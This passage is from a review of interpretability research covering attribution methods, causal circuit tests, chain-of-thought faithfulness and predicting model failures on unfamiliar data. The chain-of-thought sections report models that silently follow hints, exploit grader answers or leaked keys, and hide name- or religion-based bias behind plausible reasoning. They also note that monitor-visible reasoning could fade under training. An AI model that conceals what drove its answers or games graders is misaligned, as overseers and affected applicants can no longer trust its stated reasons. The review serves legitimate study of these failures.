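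Each of the first two symbols matters only in combination with the other, so ordinary attribution would be the wrong tool. The researchers instead tested methods that score pairs of symbols, and checked whether the first two scored highest. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others from 0 to N − 1, where N is the length of the string, and divided the rank of the correct partner by N − 1. An average of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about chance.

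All the methods in the table below need a replacement for a removed symbol. The columns show three choices: symbols from valid strings, symbols from invalid strings, and a list of zeros.

| Method | From valid strings | From invalid strings | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

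Group ablation removes a pair of symbols and measures how much the output changes, while Archipelago keeps only the chosen symbols. The Shapley index averages a pair's effect over every combination of the other symbols, and integrated Hessians extend integrated gradients to pairs. The same method's performance can go from chance to perfect, or from perfect to worse than chance, depending only on what replaces the removed symbols.

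The second language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets. Replacing each bracket with the other type gave group ablation and the Shapley index perfect scores, while replacing it with zeros gave them 0.684 and 0.555 respectively. Jumelet concludes that Archipelago and integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the right interactions. That is a fair conclusion for the bracket language, but each method scored perfectly on the simpler language with one choice of replacement.

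Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a much larger model, which they had trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. Zeros, which had done badly on the artificial languages, now gave some of the best scores, between 0.70 and 0.75 for the three best methods. Either success on artificial languages doesn't carry over to real ones, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than they expected. They can't tell which, because they don't know the correct interactions for English, as they did for the artificial languages.

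### A limit on attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can fail however carefully people apply them. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline:

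Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

A feature-scoring method is linear if the scores it gives for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores it gives for each. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for answering questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

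An example with one feature shows why. Take a baseline of x = 0, an input of x = 1, and two possible models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 for each function. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77. If x were a loan applicant's income, she could not tell from the score whether earning a little more would help.

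The theorem doesn't show that these methods fail on every real model, many of which may be better behaved than g. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, which answers the question. Running the model again at x = 1.1 also answers it, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach once someone has specified exactly what they want to know. The premise that behavioural tests leave something important unanswered is false for such questions.

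### Causal tests in large models

Attention has not become a better guide in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes write a word after being told not to. Where the pressure to write the word was strongest, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model wrote it and 0.012 when it didn't. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The study calls attention a "routing" signal because it shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

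Researchers who study the internal workings of large models therefore usually define faithfulness causally. As Lee and colleagues describe the standard, an explanation is faithful if it identifies parts that cause the behaviour, and researchers verify this by intervening on them. For a circuit, a common measure, which Marks and colleagues also used, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

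M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every candidate part ablated. The metric m measures the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the correct verb than an incorrect one. If this difference is 4 for M, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Ablating parts of a network resembles applying the sufficiency test to words, and it has a similar weakness. It can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. When Karvonen and Marks zeroed one direction in the Gemma-3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers, but this doesn't show that the direction's function was to produce valid answers. Replacing activations with their averages is less disruptive, but a combination of averages may still be unnatural.

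Lee and colleagues add that many causal claims about features are hard to disprove. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Different features can also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. A second circuit might also score 0.75, and the formula would not show which one the model normally uses. Lee and colleagues would accept a causal explanation for debugging only if it named a stable part of the model, predicted what changing that part would do, and stated in advance what result would count as failure.

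## Written reasoning as evidence of why a model answered

Most people who use a language model get their explanation from its written reasoning (also called a chain of thought), the steps that the model writes out before its answer, and never see a circuit or a heatmap. Researchers rely on written reasoning too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used it also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

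A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, computing each from all the text so far. The reasoning steps it writes before an answer can therefore affect that answer, much as notes help a person with long division. But the prompt can also affect the answer in ways that don't appear in the steps. Training doesn't reliably correct this, because nobody has a record of the true computation to compare the steps with.

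Many users don't see the full text either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original, and some of Anthropic's models left it out by default.

### Cues that the text left out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether such text is faithful, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their prompts included cues that had no bearing on which answer was correct. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user remarked that a particular answer seemed right. On 13 reasoning tasks, cues towards wrong answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

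Turpin and colleagues also tested whether models relied on stereotypes, using 2,592 questions adapted from *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark for social bias. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), each question presents two people or groups who differ in one characteristic, such as race or age, and asks something the context doesn't state. The researchers added a weak clue about each person, then swapped the clues. A model that relied on the clues should have changed its answer after the swap. Often the models picked the stereotyped person both times and cited whichever clue suited that choice.

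### How researchers infer that a model used a hint

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 came before reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and used six kinds of hint.

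Suppose a chemistry question has options A to D, and the model answers B. Researchers ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor indicates the answer is D. The model now answers D, and its reasoning discusses the chemistry without mentioning the professor. The hint is the only difference between the prompts, so it probably caused the switch.

It only probably did, because a model sometimes changes its answer when someone asks the same question twice. The researchers therefore correct for chance. Say that in 100 such pairs the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two other options 10 times. That is 5 chance switches per option, so about 25 of the 30 were due to the hint. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 cases, the corrected rate is

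10 / (30 − 5) = 40%

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results of the 2025 study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. On graduate-level science questions, Claude's rate was 44% lower in relative terms than on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and DeepSeek-R1's was 32% lower. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised acknowledgement modestly before the gains levelled off. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

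Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with more explicit hints. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Source of the hinted answer | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
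| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures come from the reasoning, which many users can't read. A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### One résumé, two justifications

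Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment found that written reasoning can also omit the influence of ordinary names, a less artificial cue than a professor's hint. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

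In one pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker have the same résumé, with two decades of IT work, an engineering degree and a military background. Both texts list these strengths and note that the experience comes from government work and that the résumé could look more polished. The text about Williams concludes that her core skills are transferable and recommends an interview. The text about Baker concludes that his lack of modern tech company experience might keep him out of the top tier, and ends in a rejection.

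A recruiter could accept either text, since every point in both is relevant to the job. But the same weakness gets different weight in each, and nobody can see that difference by reading only about Baker.

Even the pair doesn't prove that race or gender decided the answer, because the model might have given two different answers to the same name. The evidence is the pattern across many résumés. If names made no difference, switches would favour candidates like Baker about as often as candidates like Williams.

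Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, put a number on this with a formula from epidemiology:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives a certain answer when the prompt includes some attribute, and p₀ is how often it does so without the attribute. If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, R is 0.2, so the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the answers given when it was included. R doesn't show which ones. A response the attribute influenced may be identical to one it didn't influence.

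Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model proposed attributes that might matter, another program edited the applications, and the researchers kept the attributes that changed decisions but rarely appeared as a reason. They found such attributes in all seven models they tested. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application stated a minority religion instead of a majority one. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

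GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. But mentioning an attribute isn't always an acknowledgment that it affected the answer. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant, which could be true or false.

### Whether silence means the reasoning is false

Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't report everything that happened in a large network, so an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete.

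One of their tests sampled many responses to the same hinted question. If the model could report the hint but usually left it out, some of the samples should mention it. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. When the answer was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, drawing more samples hardly raised that chance for these small models.

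They also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer at all. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question x followed by reasoning c. Adding the hint gives a new question, xₕ, and new reasoning, cₕ. The researchers mixed the two:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The researchers measured the indirect effect using the original question, so any change in the answer must come through the reasoning. With the professor's hint, the effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The answers therefore depended partly on the written reasoning.

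This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, but it is less help to somebody checking for discrimination. Baker's rejection may well have depended on the sentence about tech company experience, but he would want to know why that sentence counted against him and not against Williams. He also gets only one explanation rather than sixteen. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions well, since the 2025 study found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

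### When the answer depends on the written steps

A more promising reply is that these problems arise mainly on easy tasks. If a model can answer at once, it can write any justification afterwards. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that, on a hard enough task, a model has to put its reasoning into text to succeed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that suggest the text might contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even if it leaves some things out.

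Emmons and colleagues tested the argument in 2025 on Google's Gemini models by making the hints hard to use. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated this on 11 models from six families. A simple hint gives the answer outright, while a complex one might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

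Every model silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, by 3 percentage points for the least affected models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints the excess was at most 5 points, and models that did follow them usually wrote out the arithmetic. Dhoot acknowledges that the excess may be smaller partly because models ignored hints they didn't try to decode or couldn't decode. In a further experiment, models mostly wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. This is encouraging, but it means that the openness is partly a habit, and Dhoot warns that training against monitors could remove it.

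Bürger and colleagues found a serious gap in the argument, which is that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer and still not state what influenced it. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records with 22 entries and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have been justifying an answer the model already had. Then they deleted one entry at a time and sampled at least a thousand responses. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

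The researchers also checked when the entry influenced the answer. They took reasoning written without the entry and added the entry to the prompt only at the point where the model settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and about 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, by changing the reasoning steps. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, this could happen because a model makes many small choices as it writes, and hidden information can influence each one while the text stays plausible.

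The two sets of results are consistent, given what the models needed the reasoning for. Dhoot's models had to decode the hint, so the decoding appeared in the text. Qwen had to work out a diagnosis, but it needed no calculation to recognize that a patient was a woman. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable when using the information takes several successive steps. This would help people who worry about a model carrying out a complicated plan, but it would help much less with fairness, because using a name on a résumé requires no such steps.

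Bürger and colleagues tested models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their result is about reasons that models leave out of their written reasoning. Those reasons are not necessarily bad, since a patient's sex can be proper evidence for a diagnosis.

### Whether newer models acknowledge more

There is no good evidence of a general rise in acknowledgement since 2025, partly because the measurements vary so much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 study and either 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on how Young classified the same responses. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed, but an improvement between generations would have to be very large to stand out against differences like these.

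*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post, is the broadest recent comparison and covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its newer models use hints too rarely for the test to work. The post found that they still follow hints, though less often than the models in the 2025 study. It also failed to reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, and found that an older Claude judge counted far fewer acknowledgements than a newer one in the same texts.

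Comparisons within the post are safer because the judge stays the same. OpenAI's models got worse at acknowledging hints, from fairly often with GPT-5 to rarely with the GPT-5.6 models. However, both results come from summaries, which may omit mentions of a hint that were in the original.

The post's most useful finding is that all 30 models acknowledged a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of these models may have solved the question on their own at the second attempt. After the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

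Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The rate also fell for every model, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the same material came through a tool instead of the user's message. Tests that put an explicit hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how faithful the reasoning would be in a hiring system that retrieves résumés and infers race from a name.

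### What a stated reason can support

If a model's reasoning cites an applicant's religion as grounds for rejection, a bank should take that seriously. The model may have mentioned religion even though it made no difference, but the bank now knows to test whether changing the religion in other applications changes the decisions.

Reasoning that does not mention a factor is much weaker evidence. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that religion swayed a decision, and that the reasoning mentions religion in 12.4% of the decisions religion sways, as in the loan example, and never otherwise. Finding no mention then lowers the chance only to 47%. If that rate were 89.9%, the highest in Young's tests, finding no mention would lower the chance to 9%. But the bank can find out which rate applies to religion only by running paired applications, and those would already show whether religion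 matters.

Reading more transcripts doesn't solve this, because the omissions are systematic. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where the decision had changed and found no acknowledgement in any of the transcripts.

A stated shortcut is also informative about trustworthiness. If the reasoning cites the grader's expected answer, an engineer has good reason to doubt that the model will do as well when that answer is unavailable. Reasoning that cites only relevant facts gives her little assurance, since the thyroid model's diagnoses also depended on entries that its reasoning left out.

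An omission from a model's written reasoning may be least informative about whether the model has the right reasons. A model that copies a correct answer from a leaked key gets full marks, and the results on correct hints suggest that its reasoning is less likely to mention the key when the copied answer is correct. That reasoning can look just like that of a model that solved the problem.

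## Predicting failure on unseen data

The obvious way to check whether a model is trustworthy is to test it on data unlike its training data. Looking inside the model is worth the extra effort only if it predicts failures that more testing would miss, or predicts failures earlier or with fewer resources than testing would. In two well-known cases, testing revealed the failure before anyone looked inside the model.

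### Judging sentences by their shared words

MNLI is a standard dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. In 2019, BERT got 84% of the test pairs right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were taking a shortcut by assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so a model using it would lose little accuracy on an ordinary test.

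They therefore built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though the second sentence uses only words from the first. Other pairs tested narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first or a complete clause within it.

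When the second sentence did follow from the first, all four models were at least 92% accurate on every version. The table shows the models' accuracy on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where the second sentence did not follow. Guessing would get 50% of the HANS pairs right.

| Model | MNLI | HANS: shared words | HANS: unbroken run | HANS: complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
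| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

People recruited online also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The researchers formed their hypothesis by thinking about the training data, without looking inside a model, and found the failure with the new test. The test results also largely explained the failure, since a model using the shortcut would get the same near-perfect scores on one half of HANS and near-zero scores on the other.

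A probe might even have given false reassurance. McCoy and colleagues cite BERT's good performance on tests of subject-verb agreement as evidence that it can tell subjects from objects. Yet it got 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped the subject and object. A probe that found the subject-object distinction in BERT's activations would not have shown that BERT failed to use it for inference.

The remedy was also behavioural. When the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT got nearly all of HANS right, and its MNLI score did not fall. The improvement carried over only partly to a different set of sentences that made comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

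### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

The researchers used two collections of X-rays. One combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones from scientific papers and websites, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The other came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain and should have had fewer differences of this kind. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both.

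DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the collection used for training, but only between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection. They lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish collection did not prevent this drop.

The researchers looked for specific shortcuts only after seeing these drops, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They began with heatmaps, using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, and the markers that identify the left and right sides of the body.

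They then trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. A generator has to change whatever distinguishes the two groups, so its changes show which features a classifier could use. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of COVID-19, but often also altered the markers and the image borders. The original networks usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the generators had changed features that the networks relied on, but this doesn't show which changes mattered.

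By editing the X-rays by hand, the researchers showed that the network relied on the markers. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. As with the source tag in the horse photos, editing the image gives better evidence of what the network relies on than a heatmap does.

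Testing at other hospitals found the failure, and interpretability tools helped explain it. DeGrave and colleagues argue that external testing is not enough, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. Their networks relied partly on where the patient's shoulders appeared in the image, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both collections. Using this shortcut would therefore improve a network's score on an external test too. The heatmaps suggested the shortcut, and moving the shoulders in an image confirmed it.

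That is a good argument for looking at what a model uses as well as how it scores. It is a weaker argument for tools that explain models, because some of the faults were visible in the data. Averaging all the images from each source showed the differences in markers and borders without any network.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

A hospital can run an external test only if it has correct diagnoses for the new patients. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's activations can be used to identify its wrong answers to unfamiliar prompts when the correct answers aren't available.

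They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, on five tasks. In each they changed details of the prompt that should not affect the answer:

- **Names:** given a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, pick the other one. The changes included using the names of ancient Chinese poets.
- **Prices:** decide whether an item's price is between two limits. The changes included replacing dollars with pounds.
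- **Cities:** name the country a city is in. The changes included taking all the examples in the prompt from one country.
- **Multiple choice:** answer questions from MMLU. The changes included adding a fifth option, "The correct answer is A".
- **Withholding:** follow an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. The changes included quoting longer passages from the books.

For each task, earlier research had suggested a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer. In the names task, this is whether the answer is the first or the second name. To find where the activations hold the variable, the team trained a set of directions using swaps of this form:

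h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations for the base and source prompts, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the chosen directions. If those directions encode the variable, the model should now answer the base prompt as though the variable had its value from the source prompt.

Their main prediction method, counterfactual simulation, uses these swaps to check new prompts. Suppose the model reads a sentence about Li Bai and Du Fu and picks the first name. The researchers copy the variable from this prompt into ten English prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The model should now pick the first name in all ten, whichever name it picked before. If it does in nine, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model never clearly computed the variable for the Chinese names, so its answer to the original prompt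 is less likely to be right.

The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a small classifier to predict the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the same directions and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

The researchers compared both methods with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer, and with ordinary probes trained to predict whether an answer is right. One probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, and another read them at the location of the causal variable. Half of the answers in every test were wrong, and the table gives each method's AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions, which slightly favors confidence over the other methods.

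| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, unchanged | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, unchanged | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Prices, pounds | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cities, unchanged | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
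| Cities, one-country examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, unchanged | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice, fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Withholding, unchanged | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Withholding, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On unchanged prompts, an ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. When the prompts were changed, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings tested, and the reported average improvement over earlier methods was about 14%.

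Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence where the model was least accurate. When the examples in the cities task all came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation (both had AUCs of 0.93). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while that for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

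### Why a causal variable might carry over

An ordinary probe can learn anything in the activations that tends to accompany wrong answers. In the prices task, the model might make most of its mistakes on prices with two decimal places, and a probe could do well by detecting decimals. If a change of currency then causes mistakes on whole-number prices too, the probe will miss them.

The causal variable is part of the process that produces the answer. The later layers have the same weights whatever the currency, so they should turn the variable into an answer in much the same way. If the variable's value is unclear, the answer is uncertain for pounds as well as dollars.

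Counterfactual simulation will still give a wrong answer a high score if the model is firmly mistaken, for example about which country a city is in. Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Causal findings may also fail to hold on new data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites a case in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle under distribution shift.

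To use the method, researchers also need to know which variable to look for. They already knew a good deal about how models do these five tasks, but nobody has a comparable account of how a network estimates the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the multiple-choice task, the known variable concerned only the position of the answer, and the method had no advantage on unchanged questions.

Ranking answers also doesn't predict how well a model will do overall. Because the researchers fixed the share of wrong answers at half, their results don't show whether the method could have predicted that accuracy on the names task would fall from 98% to 83% with Chinese names. Research that compares whole models comes closer to testing this. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models develop during training, describes a 2025 study of hundreds of small models that found correlations between their attention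 patterns and their behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### A mixed result on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same two methods on a more practical task. They asked language models whether a program was correct, yes or no, and tried to predict which answers were wrong. They trained the predictors on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on others, such as Java. They also trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on another.

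When the programming language changed, value probing was the best method for predicting wrong verdicts from Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model. Its AUC averaged 0.04 higher than that of the best method that did not use a causal variable. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, no method stood out. No method for predicting wrong verdicts transferred reliably between the two collections of problems.

The result for Qwen also supports the causal explanation less than it first appears to. Value probing beat the model's confidence by 0.11 on familiar programming languages and by 0.09 on unfamiliar ones. If causal variables are especially robust, we would expect this lead to grow under distribution shift, as counterfactual simulation's lead did in four of the five pairs of rows in the table above.

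Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better across collections, but largely because the predictors detected hard problems. They were much worse at identifying which of several solutions to the same problem was correct. A predictor with a good overall AUC could therefore still be of little help to a team choosing between solutions.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful prompts

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help under distribution shift. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, prompts in which the user intends harm. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for the shifted test. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, and the team reserved some types of jailbreak for the shifted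 test. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A plain linear probe uses every number in the activations and can pick up accidental patterns. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

The plain probe instead generalized better than the classifiers built on autoencoder features. It had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

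Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. The team also trained plain probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, using all the features. This lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data would have hidden most of the loss.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, whose features had exposed flaws in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless training data contained questions. The team fixed such problems before the comparison, which also helped the plain probe. But they think they could have found the problems by simpler means, such as looking at the texts to which a plain probe responds most strongly.

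Together with similar findings elsewhere, these results led the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept them as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour. The winning probe also reads activations, so the experiment is not evidence against looking inside models in general. The experiment also tested how well the methods recognise a kind of prompt, which is not quite the same as predicting when the model will fail.

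In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) traced the weakness of sparse autoencoders to the directions they learn for their features. They trained autoencoders on artificial data that left out certain combinations of concepts. The data might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. The autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. The researchers then replaced the part that decides which features are active with a slower method that solves each input from scratch. This did not fix the problem while the autoencoders kept their learned directions, but the slower method worked almost perfectly with the correct ones.

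They argue that plain probes can fail on new combinations too, because a network represents many more concepts than its activations have numbers. By their estimate, picking out 100 active concepts from a million takes about 920 numbers if the method can be nonlinear, but about 20,000 if it must be linear. A typical language model's activations have about 4,000. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, their slower method with learned directions beat a standard sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. It beat a plain probe on the much smaller Pythia-70M.

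### What a fair comparison needs

The methods should learn from the same data. If one of them helps to clean the data, as the autoencoders did at DeepMind, the comparison should include a version without that cleaning. Otherwise nobody can tell how much the cleaning helped.

They should also have the same budget. In the experiments on code, counterfactual simulation needed 16 extra runs of the model for every answer it checked. With similar compute, a team could run 16 rewordings of the prompt and count how often the answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with such a baseline, and the confidence score they did compare it with needs no extra runs. The budget should also include the work of finding the causal variable.

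Strong baselines matter because weak ones make a method look better than it is. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) point out that earlier successes with sparse autoencoders, including SHIFT, each studied one example in detail, with comparisons of varying rigour. In a forum post about the same research, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that their own promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a better baseline.

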